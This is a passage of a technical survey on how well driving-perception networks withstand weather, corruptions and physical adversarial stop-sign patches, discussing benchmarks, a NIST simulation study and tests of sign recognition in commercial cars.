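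The last two rows of the table also give conflicting results for adversarial training, which raised average accuracy from 77% to 81% but worsened the mCE from 100 to 108. The mCE here is calculated relative to the ordinary network's error instead of AlexNet's, so the rise in fog error from 10% to 27% counts as nearly tripling, while the fall in shot noise error from 32% to 17% counts as roughly halving. A developer working on a car for foggy roads should look at the fog row instead of either summary.

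A defence that attackers have beaten can still help a network cope with natural changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a network trained with adversarial logit pairing, a defence that other researchers had already bypassed. On sequences of slightly changing images, such as a photograph that gradually tilts, the defence made the network change its answer about 41% less often.

### New photographs instead of altered ones

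Simulated corruptions are only a substitute for real conditions. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions to see whether resistance to artificial changes carried over to unaltered photographs from other sources. These sources included ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set.

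The comparison has to allow for ordinary accuracy. Suppose one network's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on the new photographs, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second still gets more right, but it loses much more. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve, β, that predicts a standard network's accuracy on the new photographs from its accuracy on the original ones. A network's *effective robustness* is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

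$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{original}}(f)\big).$$

They then correlated effective robustness on ImageNetV2 with robustness to artificial changes. The correlation was 0.24 for simulated corruptions and −0.05 for attacks, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none, so resistance to attacks did not predict performance on the new photographs.

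Adversarial training did help with small natural changes. In one test, Taori and colleagues scored each network on its worst answer among about 20 neighbouring video frames. Adversarially trained networks beat the prediction by an average of 6.7 percentage points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another. But on the first set, the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were still 8.5 points less accurate on average than the same network with ordinary training, because holding up better between frames did not make up for their lower accuracy to begin with.

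ImageNetV2 contains everyday photographs rather than images of bad weather, so these correlations do not directly show whether resistance to attacks predicts resistance to weather in driving. The experiment is better evidence of the general problem that a network can improve a great deal on an artificial test but hardly at all on real images.

### Detectors and street scenes in 2025 and 2026

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) extends the comparison to 61 object detectors and 76 segmentation networks. Some of the segmentation networks were trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes from German and neighbouring cities. The attack score is a network's accuracy after 20 steps of a gradient attack. The corruption score is its accuracy under the corruption that lowers it most, at the third of five severity levels.

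| Comparison between networks | Object detectors | Segmentation networks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy and corruption score | strong positive link | positive link |
| Attack score and corruption score | no link found | positive but not strong, and only for L2 attacks |

An L2 attack limits the length of the whole change, which is the distance used in the formula above. Under an L-infinity budget of 8, almost every segmentation network failed completely. If all the networks score close to zero, we can't tell from their scores which would do better in fog, so the lack of a link under that budget is weak evidence that the two kinds of resistance are unrelated.

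The detector result has a similar weakness. The detectors scored reasonably under most corruptions but almost zero under simulated 3D fog and two kinds of motion blur, which pulled down every worst-case score. The paper reports that its findings also hold for average scores, so this matters less. The paper also used general-purpose attacks, and attacks designed for detectors might rank the networks differently.

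A detector design's corruption and attack scores can differ widely. TOOD, for example, did well under corruptions, but its resistance to attack depended on its *backbone*, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. Its attack score was relatively high with the Swin-B backbone but among the lowest of all the detectors with ConvNeXt-B.

Even simulated fog is a poor guide to real fog. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, took segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and compared their scores under simulated corruptions with their scores on ACDC, a set of real street scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow:

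| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 | all of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that simulated corruptions are a reliable substitute when comparing networks overall, which is reasonable for a first ranking. However, the correlations do not appear to control for clean accuracy, so part of the 0.76 correlation may only reflect that some networks are better at everything. The correlation of 0.35 for fog is too low for a developer to choose a network for foggy roads from simulated fog alone.

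Weak correlations like these also cannot be combined to infer another. If attack scores had a correlation of 0.5 with scores in simulated fog, then given the 0.35 correlation between scores in simulated and real fog, the correlation between attack scores and scores in real fog could be anything from −0.64 to 0.99.

### Whether training for one helps with the other

Recent studies of training have also had mixed results. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) describes earlier work in which adversarial training made networks worse at handling data unlike their training data, but finds that adversarial changes can improve this ability under some conditions.

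*IPG* (2025) reports that object detectors trained with adversarial patches also coped better with random noise and with ordinary objects blocking the view. Adversarial patches are small areas that an attacker fills with a harmful pattern. A patch hides part of the scene, much as a branch or a parked van does, so the improvement with blocked views is plausible. These results are not evidence that such training helps in fog, which dims the whole picture.

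Training on fog itself has a more predictable effect. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) compares a drone detector trained on both clear and foggy images with one trained without fog. In moderate fog, the fog-trained detector scored 0.32 higher on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. In heavy fog it scored only 0.093, compared with 0.022 for the other detector. Its score in clear conditions was about 9% lower. The paper also describes an earlier study of a driving detector that uses a camera and a laser scanner, in which similar training recovered about 63% of the accuracy lost in fog but reduced accuracy in clear conditions by about 8%.

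None of these results shows how adversarial training would affect a driving detector in real fog. A direct test would be to train one copy of a detector normally, one against pixel attacks and one on foggy images, then run all three in real fog and under the same attack.

### Which conclusions are safe

By definition, a network that withstands every change within a pixel budget also withstands any natural change within that budget. But few natural changes are that small. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 changes about three quarters of the pixel values by more than 8 levels, so a noisy image almost never falls within a budget of 8 levels. Thick fog changes an image even more.

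| Known result | Conclusion | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The network withstands attacks within a budget | It withstands faint noise within the same budget | Yes, on the images tested, if the attack missed nothing |
| The network withstands attacks within a budget | It copes with fog | No, since adversarial training lowered accuracy in fog on CIFAR-10 |
| The network often errs in Gaussian noise | An attack will find an error close to the image | Usually, but a strongly curved boundary can prevent it |
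| The network rarely errs in noise or weather | It withstands attacks | No, as both the distance formula and the sign networks show |
| An attack defeats the network easily | It will do badly in ordinary weather | No, since the larger sign network did well under most natural changes |
| One network beats another under many simulated corruptions | It will also do better in real bad weather | Often, but not reliably for a single condition such as fog |
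| The network does well in strong simulated fog | It does well in weaker simulated fog | Usually |

The last row fits a result in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), where four detectors steadily lost accuracy as most corruptions became stronger. But a conclusion about one type of perception network may not hold for another. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) found that the same image change affected segmentation and a lane-keeping system differently, and that the most harmful change was different for each.

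### Worst-case training for natural changes

Since resistance to pixel attacks carries over so poorly to weather, a developer can instead apply the method of adversarial training to the weather itself. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, describes this approach as *model-based robust training*. Ordinary adversarial training looks for network settings θ that keep the loss $L$, a measure of error, low even for the worst pixel pattern δ:

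$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Model-based training replaces the pixel pattern with a *model of natural variation*, $G$. This is a second network that takes an image and a setting $v$ and produces the same scene under a different condition, such as heavier snow:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{v \in V} L\big(f_\theta(G(x,v)),\, y\big)\Big].$$

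In one version, the training works as follows:

1. Collect images from two conditions, such as clear weather and snow. They do not have to show the same scenes.
2. Train $G$ to turn images from the first condition into images that look like the second.
3. For each training image, generate several versions with random settings, and keep the one on which the main network does worst.
4. Train the main network on that version, then repeat steps 3 and 4.

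Choosing the worst of several random versions suits this problem. For rotations, Engstrom and colleagues found it much more effective than a gradient search. Weather settings may behave differently, but trying a few at random instead of following gradients takes little compute.

Some of Robey's experiments use CURE-TSR, a set of traffic-sign images under difficult conditions. The experiments also test whether a model of variation learned from one set of images can be reused on another. A car maker could, for example, learn a model of snow from images of one city's roads and apply it to images of signs from another city.

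The training can only prepare a network for conditions that $G$ can produce. If the collected images show only light snow, the worst version will still be light snow. Searching for the worst version may also favour images whose labels have become wrong, as with the test generators that Riccio and Tonella studied. Training on those images would teach the network wrong labels. The trained network would still need to be tested with a separate pixel attack, because a model that makes realistic snow will almost never produce the fine patterns that attackers use.

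## A stop sign under bad weather, occlusion and tampering

Most of the evaluations described so far score a network on single images. A moving car captures many images of the same sign and has to recognise it while there is still room to stop. In January 2026, Vassilev and colleagues at NIST posted a study that tests this. A simulated car approaches a stop sign in many kinds of weather, sometimes with an object partly hiding the sign and sometimes after someone has tampered with it. The study therefore tests the same detectors on the same road against both natural and hostile changes.

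### The road, the weather and the obstacles

The test runs in the CARLA simulator. The car drives towards the sign at a constant 30 mph and does not brake, because the study examines only the detectors' output. Five detectors process the images from the front camera. YOLOv8 and YOLOv9 come from a family known for speed, while DETR50, DETR101 and RT-DETR use transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. All five were trained on general photographs, not specifically for driving. This limits the choice of sign, because the stop sign is the only traffic sign that a YOLO detector trained on COCO, a large collection of such photographs, can recognise (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023, *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*).

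The researchers varied five weather settings:

| Setting | First set of runs | Second set of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 0, 33 or 67% | 0 to 100% |
| Rain | 0, 33 or 67% | 0 to 100% |
| Fog density | 0, 33 or 67% | 0 to 100% |
| Direction of the sun | 0, 120 or 240° | 0 to 360° |
| Height of the sun | −10, 23 or 57° | −90 to 90° |

The first set combines every weather setting with four versions of the scene. The sign is unobstructed in the first, slightly hidden by a parked ambulance in the second, and moderately hidden by one in the third. In the fourth, a fire engine behind the sign camouflages it. This gives 3⁵ × 4 = 972 runs.

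Only nine of the 972 runs have an unobstructed sign and no cloud, rain or fog, and three of those nine take place at night, so the share of runs that fail is not the error rate to expect in real driving.

The second set has 1,056 runs and more objects. A pole, a tree, a pedestrian or one of two bushes may partly hide the sign. The sign may also carry black spray paint, an adversarial patch or a coarser copy of that patch, and some runs use a different, low-resolution model of the sign. The study calls all of these changes adversarial, although the ambulance and the bushes are natural and only the paint and patches are tampering.

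### Seeing the sign in time

A car keeps moving at full speed until the brakes act, and then needs more road to slow down. For a speed of $v$ km/h, a reaction time of $t$ seconds and a friction coefficient $f$ between tyres and road, the stopping distance in metres is about

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v\,t}{3.6} + \frac{v^2}{250 f}.$$

At 30 mph (48.3 km/h), with a one-second reaction time and a friction coefficient of 0.75 for dry asphalt, the stopping distance is about 26 metres (13.4 for reaction plus 12.4 for braking). The study's distance for wet asphalt is about 51 metres (13.4 + 37.3), which corresponds to a coefficient of 0.25, typical of a very slippery road. A more usual coefficient for wet asphalt is about 0.5, which gives 32 metres.

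The pass criterion uses a limit of 25.55 metres. Let $m(d)$ be the average confidence of the five detectors when the car is $d$ metres from the sign, and let $D$ be the farthest distance at which this average reaches 0.75. The detectors pass if

$$D > 25.55 \quad\text{and}\quad m(d) \ge 0.75 \ \text{ for every } d < D.$$

The second condition is there because a car that loses sight of the sign might stop braking for it.

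Accuracy per image can be higher for the less safe detector. Suppose a camera takes one picture at every metre from 40 metres down to 1. A detector that misses the sign only in the ten farthest pictures has an accuracy of 75%, and the car can still stop. If another detector misses the sign only from 21 to 16 metres, its accuracy is 85%, but it loses the sign when the car should be braking.

*Perception Characteristics Distance* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar conflict on a real test road with artificial rain. The study measured how far away a detector could reliably find a red car, averaged over a range of thresholds. On a rainy night, the detector DyHead had a slightly higher average precision than GLIP (0.144 against 0.133), but its reliable distance was only 22 metres, compared with 37 for GLIP. A car that needs 32 metres to stop from 30 mph could therefore rely on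 GLIP but not on DyHead. The two kinds of score mostly agreed in 11 of the 16 experiments, so such conflicts are not typical. The distance measure takes the farthest qualifying distance and, unlike the NIST criterion, does not check whether detection lapses closer to the object.

The criterion is too lenient in rain, because the researchers apply the dry-road limit to every run. The CARLA simulator does not correct for this, since its rain and puddle settings affect only the camera image, according to the documentation of Scenic, a language for describing simulated scenes. On a real wet road the car would have to recognise the sign at 32 metres, or at 51 by the study's own figure. The results for individual simulated runs start at about 44 metres, so they cannot show whether the detectors would meet the 51-metre limit.

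The criterion also only predicts whether a car could stop, since the simulated car never tries to. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) measured the response directly in a CARLA experiment, where a changed texture on a stop sign delayed the car's automatic braking.

### A parked ambulance

In clear weather with nothing in the way, the average confidence rose above 0.75 well before the limit and stayed there. The researchers report only that "a significant portion" of the runs went well, and then discuss eight failures in detail:

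| Run | Conditions | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Finally reached 0.75 at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | clear, ambulance | about 0 | 13.5 m |
| 325 | night, heavy rain, ambulance | about 0 | 12.5 m |
| 330 | day, heavy rain, some cloud, ambulance | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| 689 | night, cloud, rain, fog, ambulance | about 0 | 11–12 m |
| 156 | low sun, extreme rain, fog, tree | 0.70 | 8 m |
| 438 | clear, altered sign | 0.40 | 8 m |
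| 690 | sun ahead at −10°, altered sign | 0.40 | 8 m |
| 842 | low sun, thick fog, altered sign | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

In run 117 the detectors recognised the sign from about 13.5 metres away. At 30 mph the car travels 13.4 metres during the one-second reaction time, so it would reach the sign just as the brakes began to act. It would stop about 12 metres past the sign.

The first four runs all have the same ambulance in the same place. The worst weather delayed recognition by only about two metres compared with clear weather, so most of the delay came from the ambulance. Weather probably matters more when the sign is in full view. In the first set as a whole, fog and the height of the sun had the largest effects of the five settings, and YOLOv8's confidence fell as the fog thickened in all four versions of the scene.

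An ambulance may also hide the sign from a human driver until the car is close, and the study has no human results for comparison. The fair requirement is that the car slow down, as in thick fog. If it can recognise a sign only from 13.5 metres, it can stop in time on a dry road when travelling at most about 31 km/h (19 mph). *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) makes the related argument that designers have to prepare for missed signs because no detector is perfect and a stop sign may be missing altogether.

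The average did not always rise smoothly. In run 325 it reached 0.68 at 16.55 metres, fell to 0.55 three metres later and then recovered. In run 330 it rose in steps, probably because the detectors started to detect the sign one after another. When one of the five detectors goes from 0 to 0.9, the average rises by 0.18.

### The altered sign in clear weather, low light and fog

In the last three runs the sign is in full view, but it has a different contrast, texture and colour. Runs 438 and 690 followed a similar course:

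| Point in the approach | Run 438, bright and clear | Run 690, sun ahead at −10° |
|---|---|---|
| About 40 m | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Lowest value reported before the limit | 0.15 (at 31.55 m) | 0.20 (at 28.55 m) |
| 25.55 m (the limit) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 19.55 m | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 16.55 m | 0.42 | 0.40 |

The average fell twice as the car approached, although recognition would normally get easier as the sign fills more of the picture. In run 690 it rose well above 0.75 and then dropped by half within three metres. A tester who recorded only the farthest distance at which it reached 0.75 would have noted 19.55 metres and missed the drop. One possible cause is that the camera resolves different parts of the altered pattern at different distances, but the researchers did not test this.

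Run 690 is better evidence about dusk or darkness than about driving into the sun. The study presents it as a case of severe glare, but a sun at −10° is below the horizon, and the same setting stands for night elsewhere in the study. Either way, the lighting made little difference once the sign had been altered, as the average at the limit was 0.40 in both runs.

Run 842, which averaged 0.02 at the limit, is harder to interpret because none of the eight runs shows an ordinary sign in the same fog and light. If an ordinary sign had scored 0.05 there, the fog would explain nearly the whole failure, but if it had scored 0.80, the combination would be far more dangerous than either change alone, since the altered sign still scored 0.40 in clear weather. The full grid of runs may contain this comparison, and publishing it would be more useful than another example of a failure. Tests on still images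 can have the same problem. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), a patch lowered YOLOv8's score from 36.7 to 33.4 and a patch with added noise lowered it to 15.9, but these three figures do not show the effect of the noise alone.

Some failures also depend on the threshold of 0.75. Runs 117, 330 and 842 fail under any sensible threshold, because the average at the limit was 0.05 or less. Run 156 missed by only 0.05, and thresholds from 0.70 to 0.80 are common, according to the study. With a threshold of 0.4, which some detectors use by default, runs 438 and 690 would be borderline. Reporting the share of runs that pass at each of several thresholds, as Tian and colleagues did for DeepTest's tolerance, would show how much the results depend on the threshold.

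### Two drives with a real car

The researchers also drove a real car towards a stop sign that a person was partly blocking. A human controlled the car throughout, and the same five detectors processed the camera images.

In the first drive, at 10 mph, the five detectors' average passed 0.75 at about 28 metres from the sign and stayed high until about 12. At about 10 metres it fell from 0.85 to 0.15, and it recovered at about 7. An average of 0.15 means that at least four of the five detectors were below 0.4, so the failure was not confined to one of them. The study classes the drive as unsafe. That seems too strong, because a car needs only about 6 metres to stop from 10 mph and the driver had slowed to around 5 mph. At that speed the lapse lasted a little over a second, and the car could still have stopped after it. The lapse would be dangerous if the software cancelled braking as soon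 as detection failed, but a system that kept the detection for two seconds would continue braking.

The second drive, at 25 mph, is a clearer failure. The average was almost zero from 39 metres until the car was closer to the sign than its stopping distance of about 19 metres, and it did not reach 0.75 until about 13 metres. The car would have stopped 6 or 7 metres too late.

Vassilev and colleagues say these drives support their simulated results, but acknowledge that the evidence is qualitative. The drives support only part of those results, because neither involved an altered sign or bad weather. CARLA also simplifies weather and leaves out the motion blur that real cameras produce at speed. The detectors found the sign at 28 metres in the first drive and 13 metres in the second. The difference could be due to the speed or to where the person stood, and one drive at each speed is not enough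 to tell.

### What disagreement between detectors can reveal

The researchers also report the standard deviation of the five confidences, along with the average, and treat a large one as a sign of uncertainty. NIST's *Robust AI for ADS*, a 2023 slide deck, explains the team's interest in uncertainty. Adversarial training prepares a network only for conditions someone has already thought of, whereas an uncertainty estimate could provide a warning while the car is driving. The slides distinguish uncertainty caused by randomness, such as sensor noise, from uncertainty caused by gaps in what the network has learned. One way to estimate it is to train about 200 copies of a network from different random starting points and measure how much their outputs vary.

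Five ready-made detectors of different designs give a rougher measure of uncertainty. One detector may typically score a clear sign at 0.95 and another at 0.75, so their scores differ even when neither is uncertain. The detectors may also fail in the same cases if they were trained on similar photographs.

A low standard deviation is ambiguous too. For confidences between 0 and 1 with average $m$, the standard deviation cannot exceed

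$$\sigma_{\max} = \sqrt{m(1-m)}.$$

This is 0.5 when the average is 0.5, but only 0.14 when the average is 0.02. If every detector misses the sign, they agree almost perfectly, as they did in the drive at 25 mph. The researchers recognise this and treat a low average with a low spread as a failure of the whole system, but they can do so only because they know a sign is there. When all five detectors find nothing, a car on the road cannot tell whether they missed a stop sign or there was none, so it cannot use disagreement to detect the most complete failures.

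The average can also hide failures. If four detectors report 0.95 and the fifth misses the sign, which counts as zero, the average is 0.76 and the group passes, but a car using only the fifth detector would drive on. A developer choosing a detector would need the pass rate of each one.

### Whether the patches were made for these detectors

The study takes its graffiti and patches from earlier work, citing two sources, and does not describe any search for the patterns that would do most harm to its own five detectors. The first source, a survey by Pavlitska and colleagues, has a table of published attacks that lists older YOLO versions, Faster R-CNN and various sign classifiers as targets, but none of the five. In the second, *WIP*, Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2024) used YOLOv3-tiny to guide a search for the best places to stick reflective patches that show up in a car's headlights at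 night.

Patches made for one detector only sometimes fool another. In *AdvSerial* (2026), which attacks pedestrian detectors, a patch made for YOLOv5 succeeded 87% of the time against YOLOv2, but patches made for YOLO models succeeded only 16 to 62% of the time against a transformer detector. Three of NIST's five detectors use transformers, so a patch borrowed from an attack on YOLO may be weak against them. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that patches made for two other detectors changed RetinaNet's confidence in a stop sign by at most about 5%. By contrast, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes patches optimised on two detectors at once that substantially weakened other detectors.

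Distance matters for attacks as much as for weather. Tsuruoka and colleagues tested their first reflective patches on a real sign from 3 to 7 metres away, much less than the stopping distance at 30 mph. At 7 metres the detector missed the patched sign half the time, but it also missed the ordinary sign 45% of the time, so the patch added little. *Trapped by Their Own Light* (Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues, 2025) describes their later attack, which is a much more serious threat to a moving car, with reported success rates of at least 93.4% from 35 metres.

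The NIST simulation could be turned into a worst-case test. Let $m(d; w, p)$ be the average confidence at distance $d$ in weather $w$ with pattern $p$ on the sign, and define the margin of a run as its lowest value from the stopping distance inwards:

$$M(w,p) = \min_{d \le 25.55} m(d; w, p).$$

A run fails if its margin is below 0.75. The study calculates the equivalent of $M$ for a few fixed patterns, so it does not measure worst-case robustness to attack. That would require searching for $\min_{p \in P} M(w,p)$, where $P$ contains every pattern up to a chosen size.

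This affects its passes much more than its failures. An average of 0.02 can hardly get worse, and the altered sign in clear weather is a real failure whether or not anyone optimised its pattern. But if the detectors pass with a borrowed patch in light rain, a patch made for them might still make them fail in the same rain. A tester could optimise a patch against the five detectors in half of the weather settings, try it in the other half, and repeat the runs with a plain sticker of the same size. Comparing the two would separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the sign.

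## From a misread sign to a misbehaving car

In the NIST study, the detectors had no control over the simulated car. In a real car, several steps lie between a wrong output and a wrong action. The car's software combines results from many frames, then informs the driver or operates the brakes and steering. The car's movement in turn changes what the camera films next. Any of these steps can cancel a network's error or make it worse.

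### The early dispute over moving cameras

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that movement alone would protect cars from altered signs. They altered photographs of stop signs with standard attacks on the detector YOLO, printed them and photographed the prints. From half a metre, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs but 29% of those altered by one of the attacks. From 1.5 metres, it detected 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones.

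Lu and colleagues also attached larger printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it. The detector rarely misread the altered signs, and its one clear mistake, labelling a sign as a sports ball, lasted two frames. They concluded that such attacks work only from certain distances, so a car could correct the errors with a majority vote over recent frames.

The result at 1.5 metres is weak evidence, because the detector missed 72% of the unaltered signs there too. Distance did not always weaken the attacks. With one set of patterns designed for a sign classifier, the detector found 47% of the altered signs and 67% of the unaltered ones from half a metre, and 7% and 30% from 1.5 metres. The researchers also designed each pattern for a single picture, and they left open whether a pattern could work from most viewpoints.

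Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, showed that stickers on a real stop sign could make a classifier misread it. They chose a pattern to work across many distances, angles and lighting conditions, and applied it as black and white stickers that looked like graffiti. The classifier mistook the stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign in every image from a stationary camera and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car. A second classifier made mistakes in 87.5% of the frames from a separate drive.

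These networks had an easier task than a car's detector because they received pictures already cropped to the sign. A detector has to find the sign first. In a follow-up, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu and colleagues reported that the altered signs did not fool YOLO or Faster R-CNN. Eykholt and colleagues replied that they had set out to attack classifiers and had since extended the method to YOLO.

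Each group's evidence was sound for the type of network it tested, but neither group tested the sign recognition built into a car. The attack had its intended effect in 84.8% of frames, and the outcome also depends on how the car uses the remaining frames, about 15% of the total.

### Published attacks on cars on sale

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published attacks on four cars sold in the United States. To protect the manufacturers, they list five models without revealing which four they tested: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson.

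The researchers concentrated on *hiding attacks*, which make a system miss a real sign. The other main type, *appearing attacks*, make a system report a sign that is not there. They reproduced three hiding attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) and designed each pattern twice, using a different public detector each time. The cars' own networks are secret, so these were black-box tests of whether a pattern made for one network would work on another.

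The researchers drove each car at 5 mph towards a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign on the empty roof of a car park, starting about 50 metres away. They repeated each test three times. An attack succeeded if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign.

| Car | Sign | Patterns that hid the sign |
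|---|---|---|
| C1 | stop | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | stop | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | speed limit | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | speed limit | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | speed limit | 0 of 6 |

Only 2 of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, but those two worked on all three approaches. The papers that introduced the attacks reported an average success rate of 51.6% on networks other than the one used to design the pattern. Those rates did not predict which attack would work on a car. FTE never worked despite having the highest of the three rates, 89.8%, while one of the patterns from RP2, which had the lowest rate at 18.9%, fooled C2 every time.

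Three approaches are too few to establish a success rate for any one combination. An attack that hid the sign on half of all approaches would still have a one in eight chance of failing all three times. The overall result is firmer, because all 84 attempts with the other 28 combinations failed.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is too high because it counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four brands. Those four brands account for about 19 to 30% of sales, depending on which brand they left out, and different models of one brand may use different systems.

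The tests also measured only what the dashboard displayed. Failing to display a stop sign is a product failure, but an attentive driver can still see the sign and stop. The danger is greater in a car that brakes for signs by itself.

### How a car keeps a sign registered

One reason for the low success rate may be a feature that Wang and colleagues call *spatial memorisation*. Once the system detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until the car has passed that place, however long this takes. Ordinary object tracking usually keeps a lost object for no more than about three seconds.

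To test for this feature, the researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove the car past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 responded in every trial as if the sign were still there, even when it had been shown for only one second and hidden for a minute, while C1 never did.

Memory of this kind protects better against hiding attacks than the majority vote that Lu and colleagues proposed. An attack that hides a sign for most of the approach would defeat a majority vote, but a system with memory needs to detect the sign clearly for only one short period. Memory also makes false signs more dangerous, because the system retains brief false detections too.

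However, memory cannot explain why the four cars responded differently. C2 was the only car fooled even though it had this memory, and C1 resisted all six patterns without it. The two patterns that fooled C2 must have hidden the stop sign for nearly the whole approach, since C2 would probably have registered the sign if it had detected it for even a second. The networks probably differ in how easily these patterns fool them.

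### Why a rate per frame can mislead

Suppose an attack hides a sign in 90% of frames, the car films 30 frames on its approach, and the result in each frame is independent of the others. If one detection is enough to register the sign, the attack has to work in all 30 frames. The chance of that is

$$0.9^{30} \approx 0.04.$$

An attack that hides the sign in 90% of frames therefore hides it for the whole approach only about 4% of the time. But an attack that makes a false sign appear in 10% of frames succeeds at least once during the approach with probability $1 - 0.9^{30}$, or about 96%.

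A stricter rule for registering a sign protects against false signs but makes real ones easier to hide. If the car requires three detections in a row, the first attack hides the real sign about 97% of the time, because three in a row are rare when each detection has a 10% chance. The attack that makes a false sign appear in 10% of frames succeeds only about 3% of the time, but one that works in half the frames would still succeed about 91% of the time.

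Real frames are not independent. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so an attack that works in one will usually work in the next, and many attacks work at some distances but not at others. If an attack works in 90% of frames and the car needs only one detection to register the sign, the attack's success rate over whole approaches could be anywhere from 0 to 90%. It would be 0 if the attack always failed in the last three of the 30 frames, and 90% if it worked throughout nine approaches in ten and failed completely on the tenth. A tester has to record whole approaches to find out where in that range the attack falls.

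### Scores for a whole approach

Wang and colleagues turn this reasoning into two scores that researchers can calculate without a car. Let $d$ be the distance over which a network normally detects the sign, $v$ the car's speed, and $t$ the shortest time in which the system can register a sign. The approach then contains $d/(vt)$ opportunities to register it. The researchers divide the road into $n$ equal stretches and measure $f_i$, the share of frames in stretch $i$ in which the attack works. The scores are

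$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}, \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}.$$

SysHA estimates how often a hiding attack succeeds at every opportunity, and SysAA estimates how often an appearing attack succeeds at least once. Suppose an attack never works in the far half of the approach and always works in the near half. Its average success rate per frame is 50%, but it scores 0% on SysHA if it is a hiding attack and 100% on SysAA if it is an appearing attack.

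The researchers measured the three hiding attacks outdoors over the last 30 metres before a stop sign, using white-box attacks designed for the network under test. They averaged SysHA over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and registration times from 0.05 to 1 second:

| Attack | Average success per frame | Success in the weakest stretch | SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% (5–10 m) | 6.6% |
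| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% (5–10 m) | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% (15–20 m) | 5.2% |

The weakest stretch has a large effect because the score multiplies the stretches together. When the researchers tried patterns on six other networks, the average success per frame was 39.1% and the average SysHA was 12.6%.

System-level scores can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Against the network it was designed for, the appearing version of SIB worked in only about a third as many frames as the hiding version, but its system-level score was higher (87.6% versus 45.1%). On other networks, the scores were 64.2% and 12.4%, respectively. A published improvement to appearing attacks raised the per-frame success rate from below 70% to above 80%, but SysAA was already 98.2% without it.

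The exact values are uncertain because nobody outside the manufacturers knows $t$. The one-second trials show only that $t$ is at most about a second. For the RP2 measurements at 30 mph, the formula gives about 15% if registration takes a second and about 2% if it takes half a second. The formula also treats the opportunities as independent, so its estimate would be too low for an attack that tends to work on an entire approach or not at all.

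SysHA also increases with the car's speed. For an attack that works in 80% of frames in every stretch, with $d = 30$ metres and $t = 1$ second, it is about 61% at 30 mph but only 5% at 5 mph, because the slower car has six times as many opportunities to register the sign. The car-park tests took place at 5 mph, so they may underestimate how often hiding attacks would succeed at ordinary speeds.

For stop signs, the score can also make an attack look less dangerous than it is. RP2 hid the sign in almost every frame between 20 and 30 metres away and was least effective between 5 and 10 metres. Under SysHA, an attack fails if the car detects the sign at 7 metres, but a car travelling at 30 mph needs about 26 metres to stop on a dry road. A better score for stop signs would count only detections that come early enough for the car to stop. Late detection does less harm with a speed limit sign,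 because the limit takes effect at the sign.

Wang and colleagues did not try appearing attacks on the four cars, so the prediction that false signs are easier to produce still needs a test on the road. They also did not try to turn one sign into another, as Eykholt and colleagues did with stickers. In a car with memory, the result of such an attack would depend on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. If it does, a car that misread a speed limit sign from a distance could correct the mistake by reading the sign correctly up close; otherwise, it would keep its first reading.

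### Steering errors on recorded images and in a moving car

Behavioural tests have the same problem. For example, DeepTest found thousands of steering failures, but each is an error on a single image, and none shows that a car would have left its lane.

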